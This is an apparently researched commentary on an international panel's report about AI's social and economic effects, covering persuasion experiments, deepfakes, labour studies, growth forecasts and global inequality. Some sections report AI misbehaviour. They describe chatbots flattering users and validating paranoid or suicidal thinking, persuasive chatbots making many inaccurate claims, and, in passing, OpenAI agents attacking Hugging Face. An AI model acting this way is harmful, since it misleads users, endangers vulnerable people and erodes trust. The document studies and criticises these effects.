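The Panel's best evidence in this area comes from experiments on persuasion. The Panel reports that further training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, that better prompting added 27%, and that one model moved "opposition voters" by up to 25 percentage points. The main source, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom.

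Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. A control group did not have this conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. The percentages are increases in this effect, not shares of people who changed their minds.

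| Comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues | Lower effect | Higher effect | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model, before and after training for persuasion | About 6 points | About 9 points | About 50% |
| A basic prompt and a prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 10.6 points | 27% |
| The average set-up and the most persuasive one, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points | 69% |
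| The same, for people who had disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points | 74% |

The 51% appears to come from the small model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This made the small model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which supports the Panel's warning that people with little money could build such a system. But the same method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models' persuasiveness. The 51% and the 27% have different baselines, so they can't be added together, although the Panel's phrase "a further 27%" suggests they can.

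The 25-point figure concerns opinions on issues, not votes. The Panel's wording closely matches a remark by David Rand, one of the researchers, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The preprint's 26.5-point figure is an estimate for people who disagreed with a policy statement before talking to an AI that combined the most persuasive methods.

In a separate study, described by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conversations with a chatbot before the 2024 American election raised support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by two or three points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who preferred the other side by roughly 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, which usually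 shifts less than one percentage point of votes. But someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 would probably still vote for the other candidate.

About a third of the effect remained a month later in the American study, and around 40% remained in the follow-up to the British study.

The Panel puts much weight on AI that adapts its arguments to each person, but the experiments give little support for this emphasis. In the British study, using information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

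Chatbots were more persuasive when they made many factual claims, even though many of the claims were wrong. In the most persuasive set-ups, Hackenburg and colleagues rated about 30% of claims as inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The Panel concludes that false claims persuade as well as true ones. That is plausible, but falsehood does not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A rule that made chatbots more truthful might therefore leave them almost as persuasive.

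Nobody knows how much of this would carry over to a real campaign. Participants in the candidate study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and they could not scroll past it. People may also discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

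But voters now start such conversations themselves. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. A chatbot can also favour one side even when no campaign is behind it. The Panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, perhaps because the models' training data contained state propaganda.

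### Deepfakes in real elections

The Panel has less evidence from actual elections than from experiments. It reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country. The count doesn't measure how many votes the deepfakes changed.

In one well-documented case, automated phone calls used a cloned voice of the American president, Joe Biden, to urge people not to vote in a primary. The titles of the Panel's sources show that the communications regulator fined the consultant responsible $6 million and that a jury acquitted him of all charges. The Panel mentions neither outcome and offers no evidence that the calls reduced turnout.

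In the most serious case, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election. The Panel calls this the first annulment of a presidential election over digital interference. TikTok had reportedly shown test accounts several times more content supporting one candidate than supporting a rival. The company disputed this finding, and the Panel notes that the legal dispute continues and that TikTok's role is only one of several contested factors.

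This case weakly supports the Panel's statement that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, because the dispute over TikTok was about how the platform recommended videos. It better supports the Panel's separate point that algorithms built to hold people's attention can also influence their politics, though the court's decision does not show how many votes the recommendations changed.

The American midterms were a larger test. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million by October, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. The figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000. Yet the advertisements did not sway voters, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by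 deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory doesn't prove that they cost him no votes. The midterms also mainly tested advertisements, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. After the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions. The Panel should be at least as cautious in its next report.

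### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, can arise from an ordinary training method. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People tend to like answers that agree with them. If they choose agreement over accuracy even slightly too often, the training pushes the chatbot towards agreement.

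A sycophantic chatbot is annoying or misleading for most users, but it can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. If a user writes that his neighbours are spying on him, a friend might gently question the idea, but the chatbot may treat it as reasonable and help him look for proof. The Panel writes that such systems can encourage paranoid and suicidal thinking in vulnerable people.

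The training method can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Business incentives can make the problem worse, because a company that earns more when people talk for longer has less reason to remove the flattery. The Panel merges these two causes when it writes that chatbots developed sycophancy "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment".

According to the Panel, at least 24% of American adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship. It reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as contact with people does, but that users risk becoming dependent on them and give away very sensitive personal data.

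The Panel writes that studies document harmful responses "in 9% of interactions", but it cites no source for that sentence and does not name the chatbots, describe the users or define "harmful". If the figure applied to ordinary daily use, someone who had one conversation a day would get a harmful response about every 11 days. If it came from conversations that researchers had designed to be difficult, it would not show how often ordinary users come to harm. Governments should not base a policy on the number until the Panel gives its source.

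The Panel does not separate fact from allegation clearly enough when it discusses deaths. Its main case is that of a 14-year-old American boy who died by suicide after intense conversations with a companion chatbot. His mother told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the chatbot did not suggest professional help or alert an adult when he expressed distress. Other families have sued AI companies over deaths and self-harm.

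The boy died and his mother's testimony is public, but courts still have to weigh the allegation that a chatbot caused or contributed to a death. The Panel cites testimony and a news report about a lawsuit, not a judgment. It acknowledges in places that the lawsuits "allege" a link, but its summary refers to "documented deaths", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the cause is proven. Cause is hard to establish because people who are already in crisis may turn to chatbots more often. But a company doesn't need to wait for certainty before making its chatbot stop a role-play and direct a suicidal user to help.

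### Sexual images of children and women

The Panel cites an estimate by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025.

UNICEF estimated how many children have had their images misused, while the foundation counted material that its own analysts had examined, which is probably a small part of what exists. The Panel also writes that such material is "increasing exponentially". The scale is alarming, but a figure for one year cannot show a trend.

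The Panel reports that developers have accidentally included child abuse images in training data, and that offenders further train open models on such material. It is also concerned that AI toys may affect young children's emotional development and privacy. But it does not favour a complete ban on children using AI, which it argues would block useful tools for education and health and do nothing to protect adults.

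The Panel's statement that "some 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women" omits that the original figure covers only pornographic deepfakes. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* traces the number to a 2023 study by the security firm Security Hero, which analysed 95,820 deepfake videos. The study found that 98% of the videos were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in the pornographic ones were women. Two UN Women publications give different figures. *When justice fails* repeats the 98% and 99%, while *AI-powered online abuse* gives 90% to 95% for the share that is pornographic and about 90% for the share depicting women.

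The mistake makes little difference to the total in that sample. If the 99% applies to videos as well as people, about 97% of all the videos depicted women (0.98 × 0.99). The sample itself is a bigger problem. Security Hero drew it partly from websites and channels devoted to deepfakes, where pornography is probably overrepresented, and did so before campaigns began spending heavily on AI advertisements. The Panel could safely have written that nearly all victims of deepfake pornography are women.

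This abuse also affects public debate, because some of its targets stop speaking. In a UN Women survey of women in public life, more than 40% said they had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% said they had held back at work, according to Euronews' *AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026). The survey covered online abuse in general, so it does not show how much of this self-censorship is due to AI.

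### Surveillance and discrimination

AI also makes it cheaper for governments and companies to watch people. People once had to study security camera footage themselves, but software can now search for one face across thousands of cameras. The Panel warns that this makes it possible to monitor whole populations, and that the demand for data to train and run AI adds to the pressure on privacy.

The most concrete example of harm appears only in the Panel's reference list. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States that it attributes to police use of facial recognition, and nearly all of the people arrested were Black. The count includes only cases that became public. These arrests also show why the Panel wants more transparency, because a defendant cannot easily challenge a match without knowing that the police used the software or how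 often it makes mistakes.

### From removing posts to regulating systems

The Panel's call to regulate systems rather than single posts addresses a weakness of content moderation. Platforms usually take down a harmful post only after people have seen it. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen told Xinhua that people who spread disinformation can keep changing a post slightly until a version gets through. AI lets them produce each new version at almost no cost.

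A rule about system design would apply earlier. It might require a platform to test whether its feed favours one candidate, or a chatbot company to test long conversations with users who show signs of crisis. Vargiu and Nai suggest making companies reveal what they train political chatbots to achieve and tell people when they are talking to AI. Few governments have adopted rules like these. The Panel cites an OECD assessment of 23 countries, which found that national strategies on disinformation were still the exception.

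The argument for the shift is good, but it has limits. Each child abuse image is illegal, so someone must still find and remove it. Rules for large companies would not cover a person who trains a small open-weight model at home, the danger that the persuasion experiments revealed. A government that can dictate how a feed ranks political posts could use that power against its opponents.

For human rights more broadly, the Panel calls several existing tools promising but recommends no particular law. In a human rights impact assessment, an organisation works out whose rights a system might harm and changes the design before release. Due diligence means continuing to look for such harms and correcting them. The Panel also mentions assessments specifically for children, whom many AI rules do not explicitly consider.

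The Panel's evidence for these tools is a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. The study shows that regulators already use human rights reasoning, so the approach is practical, but it does not show that assessments prevent harm. A company could complete an assessment as a formality and release the same product. The Panel's statement that most of the necessary instruments "already exist" is too confident, because the Panel finds little evidence about which governance measures work.

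### Who made the choices?

Salvaggio, who researches AI at Cambridge, argues that the Panel's language hides the people such rules would need to apply to. His best example is its statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". He points out that companies trained the chatbots on human ratings and executives chose to release them. He calls this way of writing "the system from nowhere", because it presents AI as something that simply exists.

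Salvaggio traces the problem to the definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes a system that is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel writes only that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and its definition leaves out who sets their goals. Salvaggio contrasts this with climate scientists, who state plainly that human activity causes global warming.

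He is right about the wording, but less fair about the report as a whole. As he acknowledges, the Panel traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". At the launch, Bengio said that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives", according to the United Nations transcript. The Panel clearly knows that people are responsible, but its wording doesn't consistently reflect this.

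The Panel still needs to describe some of what AI systems do, because developers do not intend or foresee all of it. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. But people still decide how to train, test and release these systems, and the Panel could describe those decisions without blaming anyone. It could write, for example, that companies trained chatbots on ratings that favoured agreement and then released them. This would be as neutral as the present sentence, and legislators would know whom to question.

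## What does the report say about jobs, growth and the environment?

Employers' decisions shape AI's economic effects at least as much as developers' do. The Panel finds that AI could make economies much more productive, but the gains are "not automatic", and it leaves open who will receive them. So far there is good evidence of a change for one group, young Americans trying to enter certain occupations, but not of its cause.

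### From a new technology to higher output

The Panel describes a chain from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic results. The technology determines what is possible, and access, for example through a cloud service, determines who can try it. Adoption means building AI into how an organisation works and makes decisions. Diffusion is its uneven spread between firms, industries and countries. AI noticeably affects productivity, wages and employment across an economy only after this spread.

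Many firms struggle to adopt AI because the tools cost money before they earn any, managers can't tell which uses will be profitable, and staff may resist. An insurer might buy a chatbot for every employee and gain little, because the chatbot can't read the claims records and three managers still have to approve each payment.

Danish data show the gap between access and adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, but only about 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. These measures did not necessarily cause the whole difference, because workers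 who are keen to use chatbots may choose employers that promote them.

User numbers are therefore a poor guide to economic effects. The Panel warns against exaggerated claims about AI's use, but its source for saying that worldwide adoption "has scaled rapidly" is an OpenAI message that accompanied a $110 billion funding round.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists use the *productivity J-curve* to explain why a powerful technology can at first seem to achieve nothing. Productivity is output divided by the labour and capital used to produce it. A firm that introduces AI pays people to clean up data, learn new skills and redesign procedures. Statisticians count those hours as an input, but they mostly don't count a better-organised firm as an output.

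Suppose a firm takes ten of its 100 workers off production for a year to do this. Its output falls by about 10% while its payroll stays the same, so its measured productivity falls. If the reorganised firm later produces 20% more with the same 100 workers, productivity rises well above where it started. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

The Panel's example is the electric motor, which reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow saw the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".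 That puzzle faded only after firms rebuilt their processes and retrained their staff.

Weak productivity figures fit both a technology that will soon raise productivity, as the J-curve predicts, and one that never will. A better test is whether firms are making the hidden investments that the J-curve describes. Firms in Denmark seem to be, though that doesn't guarantee a later gain. Humlum and Vestergaard found that where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% where employers did not. Among all users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

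### Young workers in America and chatbot users in Denmark

The Panel compares two labour studies. One found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and the other found near-zero effects in Danish records. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, but the two studies made different comparisons, so that conclusion doesn't follow.

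| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month | Survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, linked to official records of pay and hours |
| Period | January 2021 to June 2026, in the latest version | Records to December 2024 |
| Comparison | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Chatbot adopters and similar workers or workplaces without them |

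*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a newer version of the American study, sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

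The update also shows that the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. The falls were largest where people use AI mainly to do a task for them. Base pay hardly changed. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. This supports the Panel's warning about "AI washing", which includes companies blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes.

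Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs often require a degree. When the researchers adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

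The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of about 13 points, while a national survey shows a gap of about two points, which could be due to chance.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and for similar people who did not use chatbots. They compared changes in pay so that they wouldn't mistake an existing pay gap for an effect of chatbots. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had already done so before chatbots arrived. The researchers ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2%, even among people who used chatbots every day.

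Denmark has nevertheless had the same fall in early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could directly explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point drop in young workers' share of employment. They also describe hiring and firing costs in Denmark as similar to those in the United States. The two countries therefore look much more alike than the Panel suggests. The Panel cites an earlier version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, although the new version came out in March, more than three months before the Panel's report.

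One possible explanation is that something other than AI, such as the state of the economy, hurt young job-seekers in both countries. Another is that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would miss that effect if both groups had the same expectation. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, so they miss the period in which AI agents became much more capable.

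The August update from Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly fills the gap in evidence on jobs that the Panel acknowledges. It shows who is losing out and at what stage, but doesn't establish why. It doesn't help answer the Panel's separate open question of whether time saved on single tasks will add up to faster growth, and it doesn't cover developing countries, where most of the world's workers live.

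### New kinds of work since 1940

The Panel's main reason for optimism about jobs is historical. Roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had types of jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary incorrectly gives the starting date as 1945; the underlying study, by David Autor and colleagues, begins in 1940.

The length of the period matters more than the slip. If new kinds of job replaced old ones at a steady rate over those 78 years, the change was a little over 1% of employment a year. If AI displaces workers much faster than that, new work could come too late for many of them.

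One early sign of new opportunities comes from Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, and that those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But people who choose to change jobs often gain from it, so chatbots may not explain all of the faster growth.

### Forecasts of growth

The Panel cites forecasts that range from almost no effect to an economic transformation. The lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest is a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Forecasts from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and from a survey of experts by Ezra Karger and colleagues fall in between. In the table, productivity means *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

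| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | At most 0.71% added to productivity over ten years | AI makes a limited set of existing tasks cheaper |
| Karger and colleagues (median economist) | US productivity growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly | Each expert's own view of AI progress and adoption |
| Goldman Sachs | Global GDP 7% higher over ten years | Businesses adopt generative AI widely |
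| Korinek and Suh | Output up about tenfold, with much lower wages | Machines eventually do every task |

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives his estimate as a rise in US GDP of between 0.9% and 1.6% over the decade, depending on investment.

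The method leaves out new products and industries. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that it also ignores slow changes in what a society collectively knows, which could lower growth. The estimate depends heavily on which tasks AI can do, and models can now do many that they could not when Acemoglu first published it in 2024.

The Panel reports two figures from Goldman Sachs, the 7% rise in GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. The extra growth would compound to about 16%, not 7%, so the two figures probably cover different places or periods. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists the 1.5 points as growth in labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, which is not the measure Acemoglu uses.

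The Panel makes a more serious mistake in reporting the expert survey. In the main text, it describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote it calls the same number total productivity growth. The footnote is almost certainly right. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) puts productivity growth in rich countries at 1.0% a year in 2016, so a total of 1.2% would be close to normal. If AI alone added 1.2 points, growth would roughly double. A finance minister who read only the main text could badly overestimate future tax revenue.

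The survey's rapid-AI scenario raises the forecast by 0.7 to 0.8 points a year. The Panel notes that most of the experts' disagreement remains even when they assume the same pace of AI progress. They mainly disagree about how the labour market will absorb AI.

In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages collapse because workers are no longer scarce. While some essential tasks still need a person, employers compete for workers to do them. Once machines can do nearly everything, nobody has to pay a worker more than a machine would cost. The Panel writes that labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once more than about 80% of tasks are automated. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes a version in which full automation takes 20 years and annual growth rises from about 2% to 18%. At 18%, an economy grows tenfold in about 14 years.

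The main argument against such growth is that work still done by people would be a bottleneck. If AI did 80% of all work instantly and people still had to do the other 20% at their present speed, output per worker could rise at most fivefold. A tenfold rise would require AI to take over at least 90% of work, including much physical work. The full-automation scenario is useful for planning tax and welfare systems that now depend on wages, but it doesn't show how likely full automation is.

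### Energy, water, minerals and waste

The Panel covers the environment only briefly. It writes that as developers train larger models and people use them more, AI is using more energy and water, adding to greenhouse gas emissions and electronic waste from discarded hardware, and increasing pressure on supplies of critical minerals. The Panel does not quantify any of these effects in its passages on the environment.

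The report explains that there is no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle, from mining metals to scrapping chips. One company might count only the electricity its chatbot uses per answer, while another also counts training. A water figure might cover only data centre cooling, or also the water that power stations use. Nobody can sensibly add up or compare such numbers. One of the Panel's sources is Google's study of its own AI services, so here too the Panel depends partly on what developers choose to measure.

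AI can become more efficient and still use more electricity in total. If a company halves the electricity per answer and people then ask three times as many questions, consumption rises by half. The Panel mentions this "rebound" effect but ignores it when it writes that sharing open models reduces AI's overall environmental impact. Sharing can save other developers from training their own models, but people also use models more when they are cheap.

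In November 2026, after the Panel's report was published, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI facilities. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year.

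The agency expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to limit that growth. It says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that developers will not build all of them. Local strain could therefore be severe even if the global total looks manageable.

AI could also affect the climate by making the whole economy grow faster. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Such results depend partly on the growth forecast used, so the uncertainty about productivity makes emissions estimates uncertain too. The Panel plans a separate brief on AI and the environment.

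## Why might AI widen inequality between countries?

If AI raises growth, the countries that build it could gain much more than those that only use it. The Panel expects this because a few companies in a few countries hold most of the chips, data and talent, while most other countries can't test AI systems or adapt them properly. The evidence of this concentration is strong, although some figures cover less than they seem to. The evidence that it is widening income gaps between countries is much weaker. The Panel reports no measured change in the gap between rich and poor countries, and it acknowledges that most studies of AI's effects come from high-income, English-language settings.

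### What the concentration figures count

| Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The compute shares come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who searched company announcements and other public sources for large systems of AI chips. The shares cover only known systems, which they estimate hold just 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. They found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and warn that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly. China's share in their data rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15%, but they are unsure whether the rise was real. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, partly because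 little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

The shares come from 470 systems, some dating from before 2019, although the Panel loosely describes the data as covering the 500 largest known clusters in 2025. The data end in March 2025, more than a year before the Panel published its report.

A newer estimate by another method supports the Panel's figure for the United States. Using customs and production records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, nearly twice the Panel's figure. Smuggling makes China's total especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, about a third of what China had,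 with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers can also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI does not count.

The location of AI chips does not reliably show who controls them. A researcher in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, and a data centre in Nairobi may belong to an American company. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Countries outside the United States therefore probably control a smaller share of AI compute than they host.

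The model counts come from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A model is "notable" if Epoch AI's staff judge that it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) warns that the selection is hand-picked and not a complete count. The count for 2025 was 50 American and 30 Chinese models in February and later rose to 59 and 35, presumably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database. A model can count for two countries if its authors work in both.

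A small program that predicts maize yields in Uganda would probably never qualify as notable, however useful it was to farmers. The count of notable models is a reasonable guide to who works at the frontier, but it doesn't measure who builds AI that people need. The Panel's figure that 91% of notable models come from private companies has the same limits. In February's version, companies alone produced 87 of 95 models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of them.

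The supply chain is even more concentrated. The Panel lists three steps at which one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs AI chips. Stanford HAI puts NVIDIA's share of total AI compute lower, at just over 60%. The figures may differ because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, which would not be counted in a measure of chip sales.

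NVIDIA's lead may be shrinking. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it, so more competition among designers does not remove that bottleneck.

### How the gap could grow

A country with good universities but no large data centre cannot afford to compete at the frontier, where the leading computing system in March 2025 had about $7 billion worth of hardware, according to Pilz and colleagues. Catching up also gets harder because developers increasingly use frontier models to build the next ones. The Panel notes that the five largest American spenders on data centres invest about three times as much as the rest of the world combined.

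When a country rents AI from abroad, its regulators cannot see how the developer trained the model, and its hospitals and banks come to depend on a service that someone else can withdraw. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had removed access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and restored it only the night before. The Panel writes that wider access to compute would reduce the "coercive power" of cutting countries off.

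Some of the best engineers in countries with few chips leave for places with more. Fewer people remain who could test foreign models or argue over technical standards, so the standards reflect other countries' needs. This part of the argument is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person. But neither country is poor, and engineers who no longer move to the United States may still leave for other countries.

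Profits also leave countries that buy AI services from abroad. Suppose a call-centre company in Manila spends $5 million a year on wages and replaces half its staff with a foreign AI service that costs $1 million. The company saves $1.5 million, but $1 million goes abroad and the Philippines loses the income tax on $2.5 million of wages. If the company's foreign clients then buy the AI service directly, the Philippines loses the remaining jobs too. The Panel raises the general concern for countries that depend on taxing labour. It adds that concentration in the AI industry lets suppliers charge high prices even to businesses in other industries.

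Finally, poorer countries have less protection against AI misuse. The Panel writes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local patterns of crime. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use mobile money and a local language, while the developer has tested mainly for English-language fraud against bank customers. Poorer countries may also have few specialists who can respond to cyberattacks.

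One objection is that most countries don't make aircraft or vaccines either, yet they benefit greatly from both. A clinic that gets better diagnoses from foreign software gains even if the profits go to California. This is a good reason not to treat every import of AI as a loss. But an airline keeps an aircraft it has bought, while a company that sells access to AI can change the model, raise the price or end the service overnight. This matters less if customers can easily switch to another supplier.

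### Capacity as well as access

The Panel first defines the AI divide as a gap in access to AI, and then argues that access is only part of it. A country also needs three kinds of capacity:

- **Infrastructure:** the data centres, chips and energy to run AI systems, preferably within its borders.
- **Talent:** the ability to train and attract specialists and to keep them, along with a public that understands the basics of AI.
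- **Governance:** officials who can understand AI, regulate it and use it in public services.

The three depend on one another. A government needs specialists to test a model before buying it, and those specialists have little reason to stay if they lack computing power.

This is a better definition than access alone, because two countries with equal access to the same chatbot could differ greatly in their ability to correct its mistakes. But the Panel puts too much weight on having compute within a country's borders. A local data centre that an American company runs on American chips may help with speed and privacy but leave the country almost as dependent as before. Access still matters, since a quarter of the world's people are offline.

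The Panel's main figure on governance comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counted 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Most of them are in the Global South. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

Both figures measure formal participation, which is easier to change than skill. Every UN member can join the Global Dialogue, so the number of countries left out of every major discussion should already be lower. But a delegate who attends without technical advisers may have little influence, and the Panel notes that most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff they need. It acknowledges that nobody yet measures capacity well, because the usual indices count investments and training courses instead of what people can do afterwards.

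At the launch, Bengio said that countries that don't own leading models have "no chance" of managing this challenge individually. Asked about India, he called it fortunate among developing countries because of its size and talent, according to the United Nations transcript. The Panel suggests that coalitions may have to pool data, money, energy and talent, perhaps with help from the proposed Global Fund on AI.

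### Languages that AI leaves out

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test AI mainly in a small fraction of them. Much of the Panel's evidence on this comes from *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), whose last listed author is Panel member Anna Korhonen.

The researchers examined 6,003 languages and counted the models and datasets for each on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, every December from 2020 to 2025. They then ranked the languages by number of models and fitted the curve

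x = C / k^α

where x is the number of models, k is the language's rank, C is a constant, and α sets how steeply the number falls. For the top 116 or so languages, α is 0.89, so a language at twice the rank number has about 54% as many models (2^−0.89). Further down, α is 1.69 and the figure is only 31%. The languages above the break are mostly official ones, with schools, publishers and government offices that produce text.

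English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom gained about four. The number of speakers explains only part of the difference, accounting for about 30% of the variation among languages with at least one model. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, has no more models than Breton, with about 200,000. Occhini and colleagues also found many languages without any models in California and Queensland, so the problem is not limited to poor countries.

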